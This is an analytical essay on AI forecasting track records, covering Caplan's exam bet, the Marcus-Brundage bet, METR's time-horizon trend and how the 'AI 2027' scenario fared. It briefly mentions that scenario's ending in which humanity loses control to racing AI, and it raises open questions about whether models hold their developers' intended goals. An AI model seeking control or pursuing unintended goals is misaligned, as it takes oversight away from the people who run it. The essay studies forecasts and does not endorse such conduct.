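In a conversation with James Manyika in the journal Daedalus, LeCun (2026) said he had not expected such a simple form of prediction to work so well for text. He had spent at least ten years on video because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything", but video turned out to be much harder. His theory gives a good reason why text is easier to predict, but it didn't lead him to expect how much a model could learn from text.

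### Caplan's exams

The economist Bryan Caplan used a base rate to make a sceptical forecast. In January 2023 he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100 on his labour economics exam. In *AI Bet!* he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver, and he bet $500 against Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI.

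By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Caplan will grade the answers as he would a student's, and Barnett wins if at least five get an A− or better. Barnett can appeal to another economist if an exam or a grade seems unfair.

About three months after ChatGPT's D, GPT-4 scored 73 on the same exam, where 60 was enough for an A. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had an independent 50% chance of an A, Barnett would have had a 7/64, or about 11%, chance of getting the five As in six exams he needed to win. After GPT-4's result, Caplan admitted, "Base rates have clearly failed me," and put his own chance of winning at 10–15%.

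Caplan wondered whether GPT-4 had seen his published answers in training, so in April 2023 he gave it a new exam. It scored 74 out of 90, and needed 50 for an A (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). Barnett graded the first exam himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and thought the margin was too small to be sure of winning the bet. The bet is formally open until 2029, and neither man appears to have announced a settlement. Caplan's original forecast failed in 2023, because he had expected AI to take several more years to do this well.

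His reference class was the main problem. The rate at which new technologies disappoint their promoters is little help in predicting whether a language model can get an A in economics, just as the history of exaggerated AI claims was little help in predicting MATH scores. One of his readers objected more generally that a forecaster who always uses this base rate will be right more than 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

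Barnett had also bet against fast progress. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* tracked an earlier bet in which he and a partner predicted that AI would reach at most one of several milestones by the end of 2025, including an olympiad gold medal and a robot that could wash and put away dishes. Because he expected an AI to pass Caplan's exams but doubted that AI would soon do many other difficult things, his correct prediction about the exams is weak evidence for a general theory of rapid progress.

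### The bet on ten tasks by 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, of which AI must be able to do eight by the end of 2027 for Brundage to win:

- Follow a new film, explain its plot and know when to laugh.
- Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
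- Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
- Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
- Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help.
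- Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
- Turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that software can verify.

A panel of judges chosen by both men will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. One system need not do all the tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The two men later clarified that the proof task could be tested on 20 papers, all of which the AI must convert successfully.

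Brundage loses the bet if AI fails three or more tasks, so AI must achieve at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks even if it does the other seven. One reader objected that these three tasks are far beyond what an average person can do and suit a test of superintelligence better than one of AGI. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI had become as capable as most people at most mental work.

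If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. At face value, these odds are attractive to Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 91% chance of winning. But both men promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the result only decides who chooses the charities, and the odds are a weaker sign of what Brundage believes. The two men say the odds reflect his "strong confidence" and warn readers not to infer Marcus's probability from them. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If he believed 91%, a loss would favour their forecast over his by about 9 to 1, while a win would favour his by about 5 to 1.

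The bet is still open. In December 2025 Marcus wrote that no system had done more than four of the tasks, and that perhaps none had done any. He is a party to the bet, and he wrote this before the 2026 models came out. The judges don't have to rule until after the deadline.

### Marcus's reply in May 2026

In May 2026 the testing organisation METR published a time horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, meaning it completed software tasks of that length about half the time. Many people took this as proof that the sceptics were wrong. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that success half the time does not measure reliability, and that unreliability had always been his main complaint. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was much shorter, and METR gave none for 95% or 99%. Marcus added that software is unusually easy to check automatically, and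 that Mythos was not far above the existing trend on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

Marcus is right about the 50% bar. A system with an independent 50% chance of completing each of three tasks completes all three only one time in eight. A reader of the essay observed that how much this matters depends on the use. A programmer who checks the output can keep only the successes, while a company that sends the output straight to customers cannot. Marcus also accepted that the 80% curve has the same general shape as the 50% one, so reliability is improving by that measure too. For his theory to hold, the curve at 95% or 99% would have to behave differently.

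Marcus's point about the trend is a good answer to people who saw a sudden acceleration, but it doesn't support the prediction that progress would stall. If Mythos was close to a rising trend, AI was still improving at about its usual rate four years after his essay about the wall. Marcus argued that no trend like this lasts forever, just as a baby that doubles in weight in its first months won't keep doubling until college. That is certainly true, but a forecaster can't use it to predict when the growth will slow.

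He did make one checkable prediction, guessing that Mythos would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs an AI system can do. This tests his view much better than a prediction that errors will continue, because someone who expected AI to replace remote workers soon would have guessed a higher score.

### Mechanism, timing and choice of test

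Marcus was partly right about the mechanism, since developers needed new training methods and tools as well as larger models. His timing was poor because he identified an obstacle without estimating how long engineers would take to overcome it. The MATH paper also lacked such an estimate. A better forecast would have taken the outside view and considered how quickly the field had overcome similar obstacles.

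Caplan misjudged when AI would succeed at exams, but his bet hardly tests his broader belief that AI will disappoint. One of his readers doubted that exam results are good evidence of usefulness at work. If so, AI could pass every exam and still have little economic effect. LeCun's central claim is still unresolved because nobody has built human-level intelligence from text alone, and the leading companies no longer train their models only on text.

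Sceptical predictions need to specify which systems they cover. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* includes forecasts that "pure LLMs" (large language models) will still hallucinate and make stupid errors in 2029, with a note that alternative architectures may do better. People mostly use language models that can already search the web and run code, so the forecasts could prove correct without showing how reliable those products will be.

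## Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's 16-hour time-horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Marcus disputed in May 2026, was the latest data point in a trend that forecasters had been extrapolating for over a year. Their forecasts for a year ahead can differ almost fivefold depending on which past models they use to fit the trend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A typical task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.

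METR hired professionals with about five years' experience, timed them on the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable ones. AI agents (models with software that lets them run commands) then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts.

For each model, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

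p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and succeeds at four-hour tasks 20% of the time. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

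The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to its horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

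Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, so a model released d days after one with horizon H should have a horizon of H × 2^(d/D), where D is the doubling time in days.

The first version of the paper, in March 2025, put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. A revision that added OpenAI's o3 gave 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks and found much shorter doubling times for recent models: 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

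### From one hour to twelve

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR's January 2026 estimate of its time horizon was 60 minutes. The table extends each trend from that release date and horizon to three later models, with projections rounded to the nearest five minutes.

| Model | Days later | 207-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 89-day doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
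| GPT-5 | 164 | 105 min | 145 min | 215 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 min | 255 min | 505 min | 320 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 190 min | 375 min | 890 min | 719 min |

The horizons extrapolated from the 207-day doubling time were too short every time, and by February 2026 the measured horizon was almost four times the extrapolated one. Opus 4.6's horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes implies that horizons doubled about every 97 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

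The comparison unfairly favors the two faster trends, because METR fitted them in January 2026 to data that already included GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Only Opus 4.6 came afterwards. A fairer test starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and extends the trends by the 73 days to Opus 4.6. This gives about 470 minutes with the 131-day doubling time and 565 with the 89-day one, both below Opus 4.6's measured time horizon. But this is a very small test, covering one model and about ten weeks.

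The estimates are also not fully comparable, because only the Opus 4.6 figure in the table includes a correction METR made in March 2026. The correction fixed a mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old method penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's figure by the full 20%, the figure would be 256 minutes, almost exactly on the 131-day trend.

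The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, much closer to the 131-day projection than to the 89-day one. Almost all of the drop came from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR suspected that the drop just showed how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

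So we can't tell from the data which of the two faster trends was better, but the data do count against the 207-day trend for this period. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes even after using only private tasks and adjusting for errors in the human times, while the 207-day trend gives little more than three hours. The same adjustments generally made little difference to the 50% horizons of earlier models, so they wouldn't lower the trend's starting point much.

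### What forecasters could have known in early 2025

The March 2025 paper did note that horizons might have grown faster since 2024, but with much less confidence because the period included only six leading models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, describes that faster rate as one doubling every three to five months. Starting from 60 minutes, this gives a horizon of about 5 to 14 hours at the release date of Opus 4.6, a range that includes METR's estimate of 12 hours. A forecaster could have made a good prediction from the paper by using its tentative trend instead of its main one.

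There were good reasons to prefer the main trend. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew from two seconds to about an hour, nearly eleven doublings, and a constant rate fitted the whole period very well. A run of six models could easily show fast growth by luck. Anyone who had learned from Tetlock's work to distrust short runs of data would probably have chosen the longer window.

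The case for the shorter window relied on developers having begun to use reinforcement learning to make models better at long sequences of actions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kwa and colleagues thought this training might provide a one-time boost from easy improvements, after which growth would slow, but they considered it more likely to raise the growth rate above that of 2019 to 2024.

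That prediction came from a theory of what drives progress and was published before the outcome. It was right about the direction, though the paper gave no probability for it.

OpenAI released o3 weeks later, in April 2025, and Kwa and colleagues found that it lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Many people still reasoned from the seven-month figure. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post about the original paper, argued that the paper offered little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The faster growth since then weakens the evidence against those forecasts, but it doesn't affect the post's more basic point that a trend on these tasks is little evidence about AGI.

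People close to the data were surprised too. In early 2026, a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. They added that their software engineering forecasts from only a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

### Why the window depends on a theory

The choice of doubling time matters more the further ahead someone forecasts. Kwa and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take eight doublings, which is about 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take 0.6 years longer, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years.

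Opus 4.6's time horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach one working month. AI would reach that point in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in June 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in April 2028 if it doubles every 207 days. Choosing among these dates requires a view about why growth sped up and whether the cause will last.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to the view that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. It found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and so provide the reward. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that developers' recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, though there were too few older results to be sure.

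If this view is right, the short window suits tasks that a program can check, but only while developers can keep expanding this kind of training. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. A developer that spends 1% of its computation on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold without a bigger budget, but once it spends 50%, it can at most double it.

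A second view is that AI systems speed up AI research, which would shorten the doubling time further. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of this research once horizons reached tens of hours. In an investigation of Anthropic published in November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use and was confident that faster growth in computation hadn't caused it.

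This is the strongest evidence so far for the second view, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR called the estimates very uncertain. The rate also comes from an index of benchmarks rather than from time horizons.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that results from released models alone could also be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying rate. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's report rule this out. The difference matters for forecasts because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a faster rate brings distant ones forward by more.

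A third group of forecasters expects the trend to slow down or speed up. Limits on computing power could slow it, because developers increased the computation used for training at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025 and may not be able to do so again. But an AGI that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so a trend that ends in such an AGI has to become faster than exponential at some point, as the scenario *AI 2027* assumes.

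We can't tell from the data which of these shapes the trend follows. The early part of a curve that will later level off looks almost exactly like an exponential, and so does a curve that is only slightly accelerating. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, makes the same point. METR uses a plain exponential partly because the data show no slowdown, so tiny differences in them would produce wildly different estimates of where a levelling curve stops. This is a good reason not to fit such a curve, but it doesn't show that growth will continue.

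A trend fitted to a short window can also reflect quirks of the measurement. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because METR had changed its tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

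This could make the trend since 2024 look too fast, because leading models that year still had horizons in the easy stretch, such as GPT-4o's of about five minutes. But it can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, which was entirely above 30 minutes.

### When the tasks run out

The measure has become less reliable as models have improved, because METR has few tasks that are hard enough. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original set. The larger set of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. No task in that set was longer than 30 hours.

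With so few long tasks, the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the changed results were strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% success at a longer task length.

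On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This is a serious problem for time-horizon forecasts, including those by panels of experts and superforecasters. Suppose one person predicts a 50% horizon of 20 hours at the end of 2026 and another predicts 80 hours. If METR can establish only that the true figure is above 16, the result can't show who was closer. METR's choice of models can also affect the answer, since it doesn't test every important release. In early September, its page had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

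On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

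Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but they also change what it is measuring. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, although the model was the same. A forecasting question about the time horizon therefore needs to specify the set of tasks and how the question will be resolved if METR replaces that set.

Even a forecast that resolves unambiguously may be a poor guide to how AI performs in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. He found that the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not released as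 much detail. But if the gap persists, a forecaster could predict METR's next figure correctly and still greatly overestimate how much research AI can do.

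## Scenarios of fast progress: What 2026 Looks Like and AI 2027

Scenario forecasters try to work out what companies would do with an AI system at a given level of capability, and how that system would affect the next one. A trend line doesn't show this, because it gives only one number for each date. The forecasters start from a theory of how AI develops, write down what it implies for the coming year, assume it happened, and then work out the following year. This produces a story with dozens of linked claims about technology, money and politics, many of which readers can check before the story's final date.

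A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains ten claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Graders therefore have to give partial credit, but they have no standard rule for doing so because most of the claims don't include probabilities.

### Kokotajlo's story from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published the story *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, the month Steinhardt's benchmark contest opened. He had summarised Tetlock's research on superforecasters in 2019. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and wrote the story for a workshop. He wrote it year by year, from 2022 to 2026, asking at each point what would really happen next. He sometimes kept a development that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one, and he expected events to diverge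 from the story quickly.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through *What 2026 Looks Like* with Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote it. The table shows some of the main claims.

| Claim | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic | 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Revenue can repay a model's training cost within about a year | 2023 | OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year |
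| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| Developers focus on running models for longer, not making them bigger | 2025 | Reasoning models spread from late 2024 |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
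| AI assistants do serious paid work | 2026 | Broadly correct, especially in programming |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political territories | 2026 | This did not happen |

Kokotajlo got the order of the main technical steps right. Text predictors became chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of agents that check each other's work. He told Collier that he had asked himself what the obvious next step would be once each technology existed, and that he was lucky to get the exact years right. He estimated model size and cost by extending trends in Ajeya Cotra's work, so the story combined a theory with trend extrapolation.

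He was less successful at predicting causes. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research instead. The propaganda error also grew over several years of the story, because each year built on the one before. One wrong assumption can make many later claims wrong, which is a weakness of the method.

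The people who graded the story have not been neutral. Collier called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" while interviewing Kokotajlo, who made them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also praised the record very highly, though it listed some of the same misses. Its writer, Scott Alexander, had just co-written a new scenario with Kokotajlo. The story's reputation may also reflect some selection, because people are more likely to remember a workshop story that came close than the ones that didn't.

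Even so, the story is good evidence that a theory can help. In the same month, Steinhardt was surprised that anyone expected AI to score 52% on MATH by 2025, while Kokotajlo had already described a path to useful AI agents by 2026. Kokotajlo later challenged critics to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and had turned out more accurate.

### The chain of events in AI 2027

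Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, used the same method in much greater detail. By then Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors included Eli Lifland, the generalist forecaster who had entered Steinhardt's contest. They wrote the story one period at a time, threw the draft away and did it again. The published version, from April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

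1. In 2025, companies sell AI agents that are unreliable at everyday errands but increasingly useful to programmers.
2. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its research on algorithms goes about 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and by the end of the year 1.9 times.
3. In early 2027, a model called Agent-2 can do most of the research, though people still have better judgement about what to try.
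4. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can take over its programming completely.
5. Faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research again. By the end of 2027 this loop has led to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down to make its systems safe, and in the other, it keeps racing and humanity loses control.

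The second step depends on how much of AI research is programming. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it twice as fast, the project takes 75% as long, a speed-up of only 1.33 times. The rest goes to running experiments, which need scarce computing power, and to deciding which experiments to run. A company could therefore automate nearly all its programming without speeding up research very much.

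*AI 2027* depicts AGI arriving in 2027, which its authors considered the most likely single year, but their medians were later. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland, replying to a sceptic's list of forecasts in *My AI predictions for 2027*, placed the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, giving progress at least that fast about a 20% chance. He agreed with most of the sceptic's predictions as a median case. The two would have forecast much the same world for the end of 2027, so what happens by then will be limited evidence of whose theory is better.

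### The model behind the dates

AI 2027 extended METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. Its central trajectory reached a horizon of three working weeks, or about 120 hours, at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. In early 2025 the best models had 80% horizons of around 15 minutes, so this required nearly nine doublings in 22 months, or one every two and a half months. No trend that METR had measured was that fast. AI 2027 projected this pace because it assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last.

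Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times form a geometric series, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 and so on, which adds up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start, whereas with a constant doubling time it would always stay finite.

The main technical objection is that the date then depends mostly on the 10% figure, which nobody has measured. Ten doublings take 29 months if each is 10% faster than the last, 36 months if each is 5% faster, and 45 months at a constant rate. The starting horizon, which METR can measure, matters much less: with the 10% speedup, a starting horizon a thousand times shorter would delay the date by only about ten months.

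A year of data is barely enough to distinguish these versions. After 12 months, the horizon with 10% acceleration is only about 20% longer than at a constant rate, which is well within METR's margin of error. After three years, it is more than 100 times as long. Comparing AI 2027 with the horizons of 2025 therefore tests mainly the part of the curve where the rival theories give similar predictions.

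AI 2027 defends this assumption on the grounds that AGI would have an infinite horizon, so growth must accelerate eventually. That is a reasonable argument about the end of the curve, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or how strong it is. The model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had thought of.

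In 2026 the team conceded that the method had serious weaknesses, because it was unclear what horizon a fully automated programmer would need and people disagreed strongly about the acceleration. They kept it but added two others, one that extrapolates company revenue and one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. For the speed-up method, Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 in mid-2026, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and thought full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

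Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post by an outside observer, made a different objection. If forecasters pick the most likely duration for every step, their total will usually be too short, because a step can overrun by much more than it can finish early. Suppose each of three steps has a 50% chance of taking 4 months, a 20% chance of taking 2 and a 30% chance of taking 12. The most likely durations add up to 12 months, but the average total is 18. Lifland replied that the team had considered both what seemed likely at each point and whether the whole path was plausible, and that 2027 was their most likely year for the superhuman coder itself. This answers the objection that they had just added up steps, but a reader who treats the scenario as a timetable should still expect delays.

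### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measure, the team compared the actual rate of progress with the predicted rate. For example, progress that took nine months instead of the predicted six moved at 67% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Result |
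|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score started at 72%, so it made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the AI 2027 model. But the graph published with the scenario mistakenly showed a faster curve, and the time horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that one. Readers in 2025 saw the faster curve, so it is the fairer test of the published forecast.

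Averaging across categories gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, and the team used 65% as its overall figure. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of those were about computing power. The team was grading its own work, so its choice of the less flattering method is some reassurance.

They then stretched the remaining timetable. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become 32, so the events of the scenario's final year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead.

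In July 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%, with a range of roughly 70% to 90% depending on the method. Part of the increase came from dropping predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly. The team also recorded new misses, as the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects and the leading American companies had not secured their systems as well as OpenBrain had in the scenario.

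The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. They were right that personal assistants would struggle to find users in 2025 while coding agents took off. But some of these predictions were easy, as they admitted, and one long passage about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* added that nobody can yet grade the claims about whether the models have the goals their developers intended.

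### Outside graders

*Checking in on AI-2027* concluded in October 2025 that the August predictions had come true only weeks late. One commenter showed how much this conclusion depended on the choice of scores. The post counted Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% on SWE-bench, which the model reached by making many attempts in parallel, and used a revised version of OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. Even accepting the 82%, the commenter calculated that progress was about a third slower than predicted, close to the authors' later figure.

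*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) is the broadest count by someone with no connection to the scenario's authors. In April 2026 it rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The rest were still emerging or not yet testable. Most capability predictions were late, but some risks came early. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before Agent-2 does so in the story. The tracker uses AI agents to gather evidence. It is less independent than it looks because it checks its verdicts partly against the authors' own grades.

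Assessments from autumn 2026 differ. The OpenAI data that Naam used count against AI 2027, which had projected much longer horizons. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. If his assessment is right, AI 2027 may have been more accurate than most rival forecasts even though it was somewhat too fast.

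### Later, then earlier

The AI 2027 team's forecasts have changed direction. They moved later during 2025, and in a reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* a team member gave medians of roughly 2028 to 2033. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The scenario had assumed that AI was already speeding up research, but some of the evidence against this in 2025 came from a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

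In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because of faster growth in METR's time horizons. In the summer their forecasts became slightly earlier again, and Kokotajlo grew more confident because his three methods gave nearly the same date. That agreement deserves limited weight, since he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the team acknowledged that existing views might have influenced its choices.

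Another update followed in November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi disagreed with the project and put the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also thought many forecasters were only then reacting to things that Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

A forecaster who responds properly to evidence can't know the direction of the next change in advance, so changing a forecast in both directions is not a fault in itself. The authors named evidence for each change. In February 2026, they also listed figures to watch by the end of the year, including $55 billion in annual revenue for the leading company and a research speed-up of 1.9. Zvi's complaint is more serious, because a forecaster whose changes others can predict from public information has been reacting too slowly.

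The theory may also be too hard to prove wrong. The milestone changed from a superhuman coder to the slightly less demanding automated coder. Since the summer of 2026, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a government-imposed slowdown would no longer count against them. The stretching method turns any shortfall into a later date. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028, but no percentage implies that it won't arrive or that the sequence of events is wrong.

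The AI Futures Project publishes probability distributions, which other people can score once the dates pass. Asked in a comment thread whether another year of data should make it more certain, the team replied that its forecasts should narrow on average but could widen if progress turned out slow. This is statistically sound, but it also means that a slow year would move much of the probability into the 2030s, and it would be a long time before evidence could refute the theory.

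### The part that remains untested

The central mechanism of AI 2027 is AI speeding up AI research, but most of the measures on which the scenario did well could have matched its pace without any such speedup. Revenue can grow because more companies buy AI, data centres can expand because investors pay for them, and benchmark scores can rise because developers spend more on training.

Steve Newman made this argument in Second Thoughts. He considered the research speed-up the most important part of the forecast, and the authors had graded it at only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. To illustrate with invented numbers, if they had expected it to rise from 1.10 to 1.20 and it actually rose from 1.02 to 1.12, the growth would match the forecast, but measured from 1.10 it would be only a fifth of what they predicted.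 This makes the 17% less damaging than it sounds, but it also means that they had misjudged the speed-up, the central quantity in their theory, when they published.

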